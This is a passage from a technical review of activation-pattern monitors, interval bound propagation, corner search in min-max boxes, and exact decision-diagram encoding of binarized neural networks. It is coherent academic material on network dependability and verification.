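One bit cannot distinguish a faint activation from a strong one. Cheng therefore allows several bits per neuron and works out the case of two, with three thresholds c1 < c2 < c3 for each neuron:

| Activation v | Code |
|---|---|
| v > c3 | 11 |
| c2 ≤ v ≤ c3 | 10 |
| c1 < v < c2 | 01 |
| v ≤ c1 | 00 |

When a neuron has bounds l and u instead of a single value, the monitor records the code of every interval that the range from l to u touches. These intervals are always neighbours, so there are ten possible results: four single codes, three pairs, two triples and all four codes together. With thresholds 0, 0.4 and 1, the unperturbed value m = 0.5 has the code 10. At Δ = 0.1, the range from 0 to 1.1 touches all four intervals, so the recorded codes give no information about m. At Δ = 0.05, the range from 0.2 to 0.8 gives {01, 10}.

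In the paper's own example, three neurons have the code sets {00, 01}, {01, 10, 11} and {10}. If f is the first bit of a neuron's code and s the second, each set becomes a short condition:

- {00, 01}: the first bit is 0 and the second is free, so the condition is "not f1".
- {01, 10, 11}: every code except 00 is allowed, so the condition is "f2 or s2".
- {10}: both bits are fixed, so the condition is "f3 and not s3".

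The monitor must accept every combination of allowed codes, so it joins the conditions with "and":

(not f1) and (f2 or s2) and (f3 and not s3).

This formula accepts 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 of the 64 six-bit strings, and its diagram has five decision nodes, one for each bit except the free bit s1. For a single neuron, the set {01, 10} needs the most nodes, three, because the two bits must differ. With 40 monitored neurons, the diagram for one training image therefore has at most 120 nodes before the monitor combines it with the diagrams for other images.

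Two older kinds of monitor are special cases of this scheme. A minimum-maximum monitor stores the smallest and largest activation of each neuron over the training data and warns when a new activation falls outside that range. To reproduce it, Cheng sets c2 to the minimum, c3 to the maximum and c1 to −∞. Every neuron then has the code 10 on every training image, so the stored set contains a single pattern, and any other code triggers a warning.

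For an on/off monitor, Cheng sets c1 = −∞ and c3 = ∞, leaving c2 as the only threshold. A value exactly at c2 counts as on here, whereas the one-bit rule counts it as off. With ReLU and a threshold of zero, every neuron would therefore count as on, because neurons that are off output exactly 0. Setting c1 to 0 and the other two thresholds above any value the neuron can reach avoids this problem by giving the code 01 for on and 00 for off.

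With two bits per neuron, perturbation bounds also replace Hamming distance as the way to accept patterns close to the recorded ones. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that Hamming distance loses its physical meaning once a neuron has more than one bit. The codes 01 and 10 belong to neighbouring intervals but differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in one bit but have an interval between them. A monitor that tolerates one flipped bit would therefore accept a jump from 00 to 10 but reject a small step over the threshold between 01 and 10. Perturbation bounds accept only neighbouring intervals, whatever their codes.

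### The guarantee

Under Cheng's guarantee, the monitor never warns about an input that lies within Δ of some training input, with the distance measured separately for each output of the layer where the perturbation occurs.

The proof takes a few steps. Suppose an input v is within Δ of a training input t at the chosen layer.

1. The values that v produces at that layer are among the perturbed versions of t's values that the bounds cover. Every monitored activation of v therefore lies between the bounds l and u computed for t.
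2. The interval containing that activation is one that the range from l to u touches, so the monitor recorded its code for t.
3. The monitor stored every combination of the codes recorded for t, including the combination that v produces, and later training inputs only add patterns.

The pattern of v is therefore in the stored set, and the monitor does not warn.

The proof only requires the bounds to contain every value that a permitted perturbation can cause, so they need not be tight. The guarantee does not cover inputs farther away than Δ, so a monitor that never warns would satisfy it.

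How much the guarantee covers in practice depends on Δ and the layer where the perturbation is applied. If it is applied to pixels, Δ must be at least as large as the change in the most affected pixel. A lamp that brightens the whole image by ten grey levels requires Δ = 10, but the bounds then also cover images in which each pixel moves up or down by ten independently, which a lamp could not cause. A slight camera shift can change the pixels along sharp edges by far more. Applying the perturbation at a later layer may suit such changes better, but "close" then refers to the network's internal features, and the guarantee no longer covers a given change in the image.

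### What loose bounds let through

In the worked example, the monitor recorded a dash for m, although no perturbation of size 0.1 can turn m off. Both p and q stay positive, so p − 2q − 0.5 equals −x + 3y − 0.5, which ranges only from 0.1 to 0.9. Interval propagation reached −0.1 because it combined the lowest p with the highest q, which never occur together. The lowest p, 2.8, requires x = 1.9 and y = 0.9, where q is 1.0 rather than its maximum of 1.2.

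As a result, the monitor accepts inputs that are far from the training input. For example, the input (4, 1) differs from it by twenty times the permitted amount and turns m off, but the monitor accepts it because the dash allows either value of the bit. Exact bounds would have fixed the bit at 1, and the monitor would have warned.

Mao and colleagues measure this looseness as the radius of the tightest possible range divided by the radius from interval propagation, which is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, in the example. For linear networks with random initial weights, they prove that this ratio falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with the number of layers, and their experiments indicate that the results carry over to ReLU networks. Training with interval bounds raises the ratio greatly but makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs, while training without them barely raises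 it.

A monitor near the output of a deep, conventionally trained network is a bad case by this measure if the perturbation starts at the pixels. Starting the perturbation a layer or two before the monitored one would keep the bounds much tighter, which may be the best practical reason for Cheng's second setting. Cheng also mentions zonotopes and star sets, shapes that bound the neurons' values while preserving some of the relationships between them, but the implementation uses intervals.

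The problem is worse in networks that process long sequences, because they apply similar steps repeatedly. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two state variables in which a perturbation of size ε at every step never moves the state by more than about 4.7ε. But the interval bound reaches 93ε after twenty steps and keeps growing by about a fifth per step. In the GRU and LSTM networks they trained, two common recurrent designs, the bounds reached their maximum width after a few dozen tokens. For some other designs, including Mamba, repeating the step adds no looseness beyond what arises within each step.

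Even exact bounds for each neuron can make the monitor accept too many patterns, because it accepts every combination of the values those bounds allow. For example, suppose two neurons receive y and −y, a training input has y = 0.05, and Δ = 0.1. Either neuron can be on or off within that distance, so both get a dash and the monitor accepts 11, although no input turns both on. Accepting an impossible pattern is harmless by itself, but in a larger layer, unfamiliar inputs will produce some of the added combinations. In the extreme case, a single training image whose bits are all dashes makes the stored set contain every string, so the monitor never warns.

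### The race-track test

Cheng reports the test in one paragraph. In the best configuration, the standard monitor warned on 0.62% of images from normal conditions. It warned at a "substantially higher rate" in darkness, at a construction site and with ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. Adding perturbation bounds cut false positives by about 80%, to 0.125%, while the detection rate in the unfamiliar situations stayed "roughly the same". The 2023 tutorial treats ten images per second as realistic for driving. At that rate, if false warnings were spread evenly, there would be one every 80 seconds instead of every 16.

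For the same neurons and thresholds, the new monitor accepts every pattern the old one did and possibly more, because each training image's unperturbed pattern always lies within the bounds computed for that image. False positives and detections can therefore fall but not rise. The test needs to show that detections fell much less than false positives, but the paper gives no detection rate for either monitor.

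It also omits the number of images, the network's architecture, the monitored layer, the perturbed layer, the value of Δ, and whether the monitor used one bit, two bits or minimum-maximum ranges. The smallest test set that fits both percentages has about 800 images, with five false warnings before and one after. Larger sets also fit, such as 8,000 images with 50 false warnings before and 10 after, and would be much stronger evidence. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and selected the configuration for its good result, so the 80% reduction is best read as an encouraging early finding.

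Some other monitors in the same trial had no false positives but rarely warned about anything. Cheng doesn't explain why, but bounds so loose that they leave most bits unconstrained would have this effect, as would thresholds that few inputs cross. A low false-positive rate is therefore not evidence of a good monitor unless a detection rate is reported with it.

### Evidence from later monitors

No one seems to have published a repeat of the race-track test since. The nearest later evidence comes from *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which Cheng co-wrote. Its monitor checks whether a question to a language model belongs to the subject the model was fine-tuned on, in this case medicine. The monitor groups the internal vectors of the training questions into clusters and stores each cluster's minimum and maximum in every dimension. A reworded medical question should not trigger a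 warning, just as a change in lighting should not on the race track, so *LoRA-BAM* widens each range by a multiple of the cluster's standard deviation. This widening has no guarantee, unlike Cheng's bounds, but it raises the same trade-off, and here the detection rates are public.

| Fine-tuning | Widening (standard deviations) | Rejected medical paraphrases | Rejected anatomy questions | Rejected law questions | Rejected computer science questions |
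|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.2 | 64.4% | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| ordinary | 0.4 | 45.4% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| ordinary | 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 68% | 68% |
| ordinary | 1 | 9% | 22% | 55% | 54% |
| paraphrase-aware | 1 | 40% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| paraphrase-aware | set to accept 95% of familiar questions | 3% | 55% | 95% | 84% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, making the monitor more tolerant greatly reduced detection. Between the first row and the fourth, the share of rejected paraphrases fell by 55 percentage points and the share of rejected anatomy questions by 62. Detection stayed roughly the same on the race track, but one cannot assume that it will whenever a monitor is widened.

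Changing the network helped more. The paraphrase-aware version adds a term to the training loss that pulls the internal vectors of a question and its paraphrase together. With this version, the monitor rejected fewer paraphrases than in any ordinary configuration and still caught more than half of the anatomy questions. In 2021, Cheng had named training networks for "better monitorability" as future work. This result supports the idea, but Wu and colleagues tested only one model, with half a billion parameters, on 100 questions per outside subject and with few random seeds.

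Grading a monitor's verdicts is another way to make it less strict. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, also store minimum-maximum ranges, but they count how many a new image violates. An operator can then choose how many violations to tolerate after the monitor is built, whereas changing Δ in Cheng's monitor requires recomputing all the bounds. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an image from a clearly different collection scored higher than a familiar one 88% of the time. For images from more similar collections, this fell to 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their ranges come directly from the training data, without perturbation bounds, so the benchmark does not test what such bounds would add.

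## Searching for activation patterns that training never produced

The 2019 and 2021 monitors compare new inputs with a stored set. Developers can also search such a set for gaps before the network goes into service. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, do this for minimum-maximum monitors, whose recorded bounds form a box of accepted activation vectors. ("OoD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

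A box can have large empty parts. In their two-neuron example, one box runs from 0 to 1 for the first neuron and from 2 to 3 for the second. It encloses five training points, none near the corner where both values are lowest. The monitor accepts the vector (0.05, 2.05) without warning, although the nearest training point is 0.6 away in a box with sides of length 1. Nobody has observed what the network does near that corner.

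### Too many corners to list

Cheng and colleagues look for gaps in the training data at the corners of a box, because the box's borders represent the limits of the conditions the network was built for. To define a corner, they choose the lower or upper bound for each neuron and take all vectors whose values are within a small margin δ of the chosen bounds. They call a corner supported if it contains at least one training point, and unsupported otherwise. A box for n neurons has 2^n corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons and 2 × 10^25 for 84.

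Each of the 60,000 MNIST training images lies in at most one corner of a 40-neuron box, so more than 99.9999% of the corners are unsupported, meaning they contain no training image. Unsupported corners are therefore easy to find, but it is hard to find the ones farthest from all the data without checking every corner.

### Encoding positions in the box

The program records each activation's position in φ bits, where φ is at least 2. All zeros mean that the activation is within δ of the lower bound, and all ones mean that it is within δ of the upper bound. The program divides the range in between into φ − 1 equal intervals, and the code for the first ends in a single one, the code for the second in two ones, and so on. With three bits per neuron, the codes are:

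| Position | Code |
|---|---|
| near the lower bound | 000 |
| lower half of the middle | 001 |
| upper half of the middle | 011 |
| near the upper bound | 111 |

In this code, unlike the 2021 monitor's, the Hamming distance between two positions equals the number of interval boundaries between them. However, four intervals take three bits instead of two, so 40 neurons need 120 bits.

### A worked example

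Take three neurons whose activations range from 0 to 10 in training, a margin of 1 and two bits per neuron. Each neuron is then low (00), in the middle (01) or high (11). Four training images produce these strings:

| Image | Activations | Positions | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (0, 0, 4) | low, low, middle | 000001 |
| t2 | (3, 9.4, 0) | middle, high, low | 011100 |
| t3 | (9.5, 6, 9.2) | high, middle, high | 110111 |
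| t4 | (10, 10, 10) | high, high, high | 111111 |

The search then takes five steps:

1. Unite the four strings in one diagram, as the 2019 monitor does.
2. Build a diagram of all corners. In a corner, the two bits of each neuron agree, so the condition is "b1 = b2 and b3 = b4 and b5 = b6". This diagram has nine decision nodes and contains eight strings.
3. Remove the supported corners. The complement of the stored set contains the 60 six-bit strings that training did not produce. Intersecting it with the set of corners removes 111111 and leaves seven.
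4. Remove the corners close to the data. The program enlarges the stored set by Hamming distance 1 and subtracts the result, which leaves 001111 and 110000.
5. Increase the distance. At distance 2, the enlarged set includes 001111, which differs from t4 in two bits, so only 110000 remains. At distance 3, no corner remains.

The distances can be checked by hand:

| Corner | String | Distance to the nearest training string |
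|---|---|---|
| high, high, high | 111111 | 0 (t4) |
| low, low, low | 000000 | 1 (t1) |
| low, low, high | 000011 | 1 (t1) |
| low, high, low | 001100 | 1 (t2) |
| high, high, low | 111100 | 1 (t2) |
| high, low, high | 110011 | 1 (t3) |
| low, high, high | 001111 | 2 (t4) |
| high, low, low | 110000 | 3 (t1, t2 and t3) |

The number of corners is not a problem by itself, because the diagram of all corners needs only 2φ − 1 decision nodes per neuron. With two bits per neuron (φ = 2), 120 nodes describe all 1.1 trillion corners of a 40-neuron box. The enlarged set contains codes that no activation has, such as 10, but these don't affect the result because the program only subtracts this set from the corners.

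The same operations could find gaps elsewhere in the box. In the example, the three neurons have 27 combinations of low, middle and high, and training produced four of them. If step 2 used all 27 valid strings instead of just the corners, the search would return the other 23, only seven of which are corners.

For a monitor with several boxes, Cheng and colleagues search each box separately and discard a corner if its outermost point lies more than δ inside another box. This check takes little computation, but it can cause the search to miss a gap. The second box may be just as empty at that point, and the search of that box will not find the gap because the point is not in one of its corners.

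### Ranking test cases

A tester with a limited budget can start with the activation patterns farthest from the training data, where the network has to extrapolate. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with common coverage measures, which favour tests that activate new combinations of neurons but have no direct link to dependability.

In their experiments, however, the filter excluded almost no corners, because it kept those more than three bits from the training data. In a 40-neuron box, at most 80 corners lie within three bits of any one training string, so 60,000 training images exclude at most 4.8 million corners, or fewer than five in every million. With two bits per neuron, a random corner is on average 40 bits from a given training string.

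Finding the farthest corners would take many more enlargement steps, and each step can make the diagram larger. When Henzinger and colleagues rebuilt the 2019 monitor, it ran out of memory at 84 variables. The corner search needs at least 80 variables for 40 neurons and 168 for 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues don't report diagram sizes or running times.

A tester often doesn't need a diagram, because a program can draw random corners, compare each with every training string and sort them by distance. The diagram is worth building to check statements about all corners at once, for example that none is farther from the data than a given distance.

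### Making the network less confident

The monitor will not warn if the network gives a confident wrong answer in an unsupported corner. Cheng and colleagues therefore retrain the network to give low-confidence predictions there. They freeze every layer up to the monitored one, which keeps the activations and the box unchanged, and train only the later layers. The training data are the recorded activation vectors with their original labels, plus random vectors from unsupported corners. The target for the random vectors is the same probability for every class, which is 1/10 for digits.

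The experiments used the last hidden layer of two networks, with 40 neurons for MNIST digits and 84 for GTSRB traffic signs. For each network, the design called for 1,000 unsupported corners and ten random vectors from each. Feeding these vectors into the rest of the network requires no images. The digit network was highly confident about vectors from many of the corners. After retraining, its confidence was about 1/10 for all of them, and its accuracy on real digits barely changed:

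| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| training | 99.34% | 99.24% |
| test | 98.8% | 98.84% |

This amounts to about 60 more mistakes on the training images and about four fewer on the 10,000 test images. Cheng and colleagues report neither confidence nor accuracy for traffic signs.

Cheng and colleagues appear to have measured the improvement for digits on the same vectors they used for retraining, which limits the result. They suggest that a confidence near 1/10 could now indicate an unfamiliar input, but they did not test this on corners left out of the retraining or on unfamiliar images. An image that leaves even one monitored neuron in the middle of its range lies in no corner.

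Geometry also limits what the retraining can achieve. A classifier normally has only a linear output layer after its last hidden layer, so the difference between two class scores is an affine function of the activations. Over a box, this difference is largest at a corner. If a training image scores 5 points higher for "3" than for "8", the difference is at least 5 points at some corner. The network therefore cannot be confident about its training images while giving equal scores to all classes at every corner.

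The network can be unsure at a thousand chosen corners, especially if they resemble each other. Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose their corners. Reading the first thousand strings off a diagram would give corners that differ in only about ten neurons.

### Can an image reach a corner?

A typical corner of a 40-neuron box requires about 20 neurons to be near their highest training values at once, and perhaps no image can do this. Ranking corners by distance may make the problem worse, since the farthest corners are probably also the hardest to reach. Theory offers little help. Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of activation patterns of an untrained network by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, but for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this bound far exceeds the number of corners.

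Retraining can use activation vectors directly, but a test case needs an image. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making one. First, they looked for the part of a picture that drives each neuron to its highest or lowest value, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back to the pixels that contributed to it. They hoped to assemble new images from these parts. For a 20 km/h sign, the areas that contributed to a neuron's highest and lowest values overlapped considerably, and the researchers concluded that people could hardly compose images this way.

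Their second method starts from a training image and changes its pixels step by step to reduce

loss = −λ × (cross-entropy for the correct class) + (distance to a point in the corner).

The distance is measured from the image's activation vector to the chosen point. The cross-entropy, weighted by λ, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Reducing the loss therefore moves the activation vector towards the corner and makes a wrong answer more likely. In one example, an altered "1" reached its corner and the network classified it as a "4".

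Cheng and colleagues show a few such images but give no success rate. They found that corners can be hard to reach when δ is small, and they could not tell whether no suitable image existed or the method had failed to find one. Only formal verification could settle this, and it would take a lot of computation. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) encodes a network as a linear program once the on/off state of every hidden neuron is fixed. A corner constrains only one layer, so a verifier may have to consider a vast number of on/off combinations in the earlier layers.

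An image that reaches a corner may still be a poor test. The loss does not keep the altered image close to the original, and if a "1" no longer looks like a 1, the answer "4" may not be a mistake. Other test generators have the same problem. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five generators on three classification tasks. Automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but the inputs did not always match their expected labels.

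The share also varies widely between tools and networks. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), a generative model rejected every digit and house-number image made by the tool DeepConcolic. It rejected 36% to 46% of the images that another tool, DLFuzz, made for three networks that classify digits, but less than 1% of those made for a fourth.

If no realistic image can reach a corner, excluding it from the monitor makes more sense than testing it. Cheng and colleagues propose adding more boxes to do this, and Yahiaoui and colleagues fit one box to each cluster of training points because a single box rarely represents real data efficiently. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had already tightened a box by also recording the smallest and largest difference between the activations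 of neighbouring neurons. In the worked example, the second activation minus the first ranges from −3.5 to 6.4 over the training images. In the farthest corner, 110000, it is at most −8, so a monitor with these difference bounds would reject the corner without any search or retraining.

Three of the four researchers who developed the corner search later retrained networks on images instead of corners. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) synthesized images of unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones and trained object detectors to treat those objects as background. This reduced false detections of unfamiliar objects by 91% for one detector trained on road scenes. Each training example is an image, so some input certainly produces its activations.

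## Binarized networks encoded exactly as decision diagrams

Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether any image reached the emptiest corners of their boxes. For a binarized neural network (BNN), a decision diagram can answer such questions exactly, at least over a limited set of inputs. Bits record the network's activations without loss, so each cell contains one activation vector instead of infinitely many. If the inputs are also bits, such as black and white pixels, the whole network is a Boolean function. A diagram of that function covers the network's behavior on every input in a region, whereas a monitor's diagram covers only the patterns that the training data produced.

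Engineers use binarized networks on small devices because one-bit weights save memory and allow fast bit operations to replace multiplication. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues presented BDD4BNN, a tool that turns these networks into decision diagrams. The journal version by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, adds parallel computation and renames the tool BNNQuanalyst.

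### From a neuron to a counting condition

A neuron in these networks has n inputs, each +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight that is also +1 or −1, and sums the products and a bias b. Batch normalization then subtracts a constant μ, divides by σ, multiplies by α and adds γ. The neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

The five constants can be any real numbers (σ must be positive), but together they amount to one whole number. An input adds 1 to the sum if it equals its weight and subtracts 1 if it does not. If t of the n inputs equal their weights, the sum is t − (n − t) = 2t − n. For positive α, the neuron is therefore on exactly when

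t ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α).

Since t is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up to a whole number k. If we write +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, the neuron's rule becomes "at least k of these n literals are true". A literal is a bit or its negation, here xj if the weight is +1 and "not xj" if it is −1. A negative α reverses the inequality, which gives a condition of the same kind on the opposite literals.

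Take a neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1, no bias and no normalization. The formula gives t ≥ 1.5, so k = 2, and the neuron is on when at least 2 of x1, x2 and "not x3" are true. The diagram has four decision nodes:

| Node | Bit tested | Literals so far | If the bit is 1 | If the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | none | go to B | go to C |
| B | x2 | one true | terminal 1 | go to D |
| C | x2 | one false | go to D | terminal 0 |
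| D | x3 | one true, one false | terminal 0 | terminal 1 |

The beginnings 10 and 01 both lead to node D because each contains one true literal and the same endings complete both. The diagram accepts 100, 010, 110 and 111.

In general, a node only records how many literals have been true and how many false. The count of true literals runs from 0 to k − 1 and the count of false ones from 0 to n − k, since one more of either decides the result. That gives k(n − k + 1) decision nodes, or 2,550 for a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50. The variable order does not affect this size. Zhang and colleagues build the grid from the bottom up in constant time per node. For a condition on 784 bits, this took 0.06 seconds, while an older method based on dynamic programming took 19 minutes.

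The same procedure builds the input region, because that region is also defined by a counting condition. If at most r pixels differ from a given image, then at least n − r pixels match it.

### From neurons to a network

A second neuron and an output layer turn the example into a complete network. Let h1 be the neuron above, and let h2 have weights +1, −1 and +1, so it is on when at least 2 of x1, "not x2" and x3 are true. The output layer has two classes, A and B. A's score is the sum of the two hidden activations, B's score is the negative of that sum, and A wins ties. Class A therefore wins when at least one hidden neuron is on.

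| Hidden pattern h1h2 | Inputs x1x2x3 that produce it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 011 | B |
| 01 | 001, 101 | A |
| 10 | 010, 110 | A |
| 11 | 100, 111 | A |

The program never writes out such a table. It works on diagrams, as follows:

1. For each hidden neuron, build the diagram of "h1 is 1 exactly when its condition holds", which links the neuron's bit to the input bits.
2. Join these diagrams and the diagram of the input region with "and". If the region contains all eight inputs, the result contains eight strings of five bits, one per input, such as 110 followed by 10.
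3. Build the diagram for class A over the hidden bits. Here it is "h1 or h2".
4. Join it with the result of step 2 and free h1 and h2 by existential quantification.

Step 4 leaves a diagram that tests only input bits and contains the six inputs of class A. This step loses no information because each input has exactly one hidden pattern. In a deeper network, the program repeats the joining and freeing for every block. It produces one diagram per class, and with ten classes it has to compare each class with nine others. Each comparison is also a counting condition, but it only counts hidden neurons whose weights differ between the two classes, because the others cancel out.

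Freeing the input bits instead of the hidden bits after step 2 gives the set of hidden patterns that the region can produce, which was missing in the search for corners. Zhang and colleagues save work by considering only these patterns when building the next block. On two networks with 100 inputs, in regions where two to four pixels could change, construction with this restriction took between 0.4 seconds and ten minutes on one worker thread. Without it, every run exceeded eight hours or 256 GB of memory. When a region can produce nearly all hidden patterns, the restriction only adds overhead.

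Joining the neurons' diagrams in a balanced way, half with half, made construction two to four times as fast as adding one neuron at a time. Using the network's structure matters much more. When Zhang and colleagues translated four networks into general logical formulas, with between 340,000 and 5.8 million variables, and tried to build diagrams from those, none of the twelve attempts finished within eight hours.

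### Questions the diagram can answer

The most important use is counting adversarial inputs, which are inputs in the region that the network assigns to a different class from the original input. In the example, the network assigns 110 and the three inputs at distance 1 to class A. Of the three inputs at distance 2, it assigns 000 and 011 to class B, so two of the seven inputs in the region of radius 2 are adversarial.

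Counting the adversarial inputs in a region gives more information than checking whether one exists. For many networks and regions, one almost certainly does, and a yes-or-no check cannot distinguish a network that fails on two inputs from one that fails on two million. Separate diagrams for the classes also show which wrong classes the network assigns. Zhang and colleagues found that one network classified most of the adversarial versions of a "0" as "2", and most of those of an "8" as "1". An engineer who can tolerate some misclassifications but not others can count only the dangerous ones.

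The largest safe Hamming distance is the largest radius at which the share of adversarial inputs stays within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it is 1 for the input 110. The program starts its search from a middle radius, which was 3 in the experiments. If there are too many adversarial inputs, it intersects the existing diagrams with a smaller region. If there are few enough, it builds diagrams only for the inputs at the next distance and adds them to the existing ones by union.

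With a positive tolerance, the answer can depend on where the search starts. The share of adversarial inputs around 110 is 0 at radius 1, 2/7 at radius 2 and 2/8 at radius 3. It falls at radius 3 because the only input added, 001, is in class A. With a tolerance of 26%, radius 3 is therefore acceptable but radius 2 is not. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call the result locally maximal.

On a network with 100 inputs, flipping one pixel was enough to change the answer for seven of ten test digits. A network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers did better, with safe distances from 1 pixel for a "7" to at least 6 for a "0", but the distances are not directly comparable because each pixel is a smaller part of the larger image.

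One can also use a diagram to explain a decision by finding a set of input values that guarantees it. In the example, x1 = 1 guarantees class A, and so does x2 = 1 together with x3 = 0. Both sets are minimal, since dropping any condition loses the guarantee, but only the first is the smallest. Zhang and colleagues compute minimal sets, which need not be the smallest. They also compute the features that every input of a class shares. In the example, all inputs of class B have x1 = 0, which is necessary for class B but not sufficient.

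These explanations hold only within the chosen region. In one experiment, only the 28 pixels in the top row of a "0" could change, and the diagram proved that none of them affected the answer. This result does not cover cases where pixels outside the top row also change.

### How large the networks can be

The largest network in both papers has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It classifies 87% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with almost 99% for the ordinary network that Cheng and colleagues monitored. The images are black and white. For many of the smaller networks, Zhang and colleagues reduced them to 10 × 10 pixels or smaller.

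The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. A region contains either all images within a given Hamming distance of a test image, or all images that can be made by varying a chosen set of pixels and fixing the rest. Over all possible inputs, BDD4BNN encoded a network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons in three hours, using about 153 million nodes. Parallel computation later reduced the time to under two minutes. Encoding a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons still exceeded eight hours.

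The 2021 tests on Hamming distances covered eight networks with ten images each. All 80 runs succeeded at distance 4, 75 at distance 5 and 48 at distance 6. Width was a greater obstacle than depth. In 2023, with 784 inputs and distance 4, the network with four hidden layers of 50 took 38 seconds on average, while a network with one hidden layer of 100 took 33 minutes. Adding layers takes little extra computation partly because a layer can never produce more patterns than it receives from the layer before it.

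### The speed-up over approximate counting

Both papers compare the diagrams with NPAQ, a tool by Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) that translates the network into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. With the settings in these tests, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. In the 2021 comparison, BDD4BNN gave exact counts and was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ. In the 2023 comparison, the speedup ranged from 3 to 2,389 times, depending on the network, region and BDD package.

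The range is so wide because the two methods slow down at different rates. The times below are 2023 averages for a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons:

| Pixels that may change | Images in the region | NPAQ | Diagram, sequential | Diagram, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 5,051 | 317 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| up to 3 | 166,751 | 1,143 s | 22 s | 2.4 s |
| up to 4 | 4,087,976 | 4,090 s | 707 s | 38 s |

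Each additional pixel multiplies NPAQ's time by almost 4 and the sequential diagram's time by about 30. At distance 5, the sequential diagram averaged 17,156 seconds on the eight of ten images that finished within the time limit. If NPAQ's time kept growing at the same rate, it would need about 15,000 seconds at that distance, so the sequential diagram would no longer be faster.

For regions this small, brute force is a stronger baseline than NPAQ. A processor handles 64 bits at once, so it can classify all 4.1 million images in the last row in roughly three billion elementary steps, which takes seconds. The diagram for that region has about 625,000 nodes and needs more memory than a plain list with one bit per image. The 2023 comparison does not include brute force.

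Diagrams save time over checking every input when the region is large. For a network with 784 inputs and 180 hidden neurons, about 319 trillion images lie within distance 6 of a test image, and checking them one by one would take years on one core. Zhang and colleagues built the diagrams for such a region in four minutes on average, with about 2.9 million nodes. The speed-up over NPAQ is a poor measure of this advantage because it comes mostly from easier cases.

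The two papers report different accuracy for NPAQ. In the 2021 paper, 26 of its 115 estimates were outside the permitted range, slightly more than its guarantee allows. In the 2023 paper, all 294 estimates were within 20% of the exact count. A change of definition probably explains the difference. BDD4BNN originally counted inputs whose predicted class differed from the image's true label, whereas NPAQ counted those whose predicted class differed from the network's prediction for the image. The two counts can differ enormously if the network misclassifies the image. The 2023 paper uses NPAQ's definition for both tools, so its comparison is more reliable.

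### Learning a diagram by asking questions

An earlier method, from Shih, Darwiche and Choi's 2019 paper *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, treats the network largely as a black box and learns the diagram through two kinds of question. A membership question is about the class of one input, which the network can compute directly. An equivalence question is about whether the current diagram agrees with the network on the entire region. To answer it, the method translates both into logical formulas and uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which looks for bit values that make a formula true, to search for an input on which they differ. If the solver finds one, the diagram has merged two input prefixes that can lead to different classes when followed by the same bits, so it needs another node.

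If the final diagram has n nodes and tests m bits, the method needs n equivalence questions and 6n² + n·log(m) membership questions. A diagram of 12,000 nodes would need 12,000 searches by the SAT solver and over 800 million membership questions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a network from the earlier work, which has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons and distinguishes "0" from "8". For inputs within distance 5 of a picture of a smiling face, learning took seven hours and direct construction took 0.09 seconds. At distance 6, learning exceeded the time limit and construction took 0.25 seconds. Learning's one small advantage was that it often produced a smaller diagram, with 12,297 nodes against 13,127 for the smiling face, because a learned diagram can give any answer for inputs outside the region, whereas a directly constructed one has to exclude them all.

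### Real-valued weights

Counting works only if all the weights have the same absolute value. With real-valued weights, a node must represent the sum of the weighted inputs so far, and n weights can produce 2^n different sums. Such a neuron is called a linear threshold function. A method by Chan and Darwiche (2003) builds its diagram with up to about 2^(n/2) nodes for a given variable order, and there are n! possible orders.

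Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, obtain smaller diagrams for neurons with a large margin ρ, which is the smallest absolute value that the neuron's sum (including the bias) can take, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The diagrams have size at most order (n²/ρ⁴)·ln(1/ρ). The algorithm builds each diagram from the root down, one level at a time. At each level it picks the bit that best separates the inputs that turn the neuron on from those that do not, then merges nodes with similar proportions of the two.

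The method processes all 2^n inputs of the neuron, so it suits neurons with few inputs, such as those in convolutional networks. Its diagrams may also test the same bit more than once on a path, so they lack the unique form of an ordered diagram. Tang and colleagues convert them into other logical representations before verification. For weights of +1 and −1, the method has no theoretical advantage over the counting grid. A neuron with an odd number of inputs and no bias has a margin of 1/n, which gives a bound of order n⁶·ln(n), while the grid needs only about n²/4 nodes.

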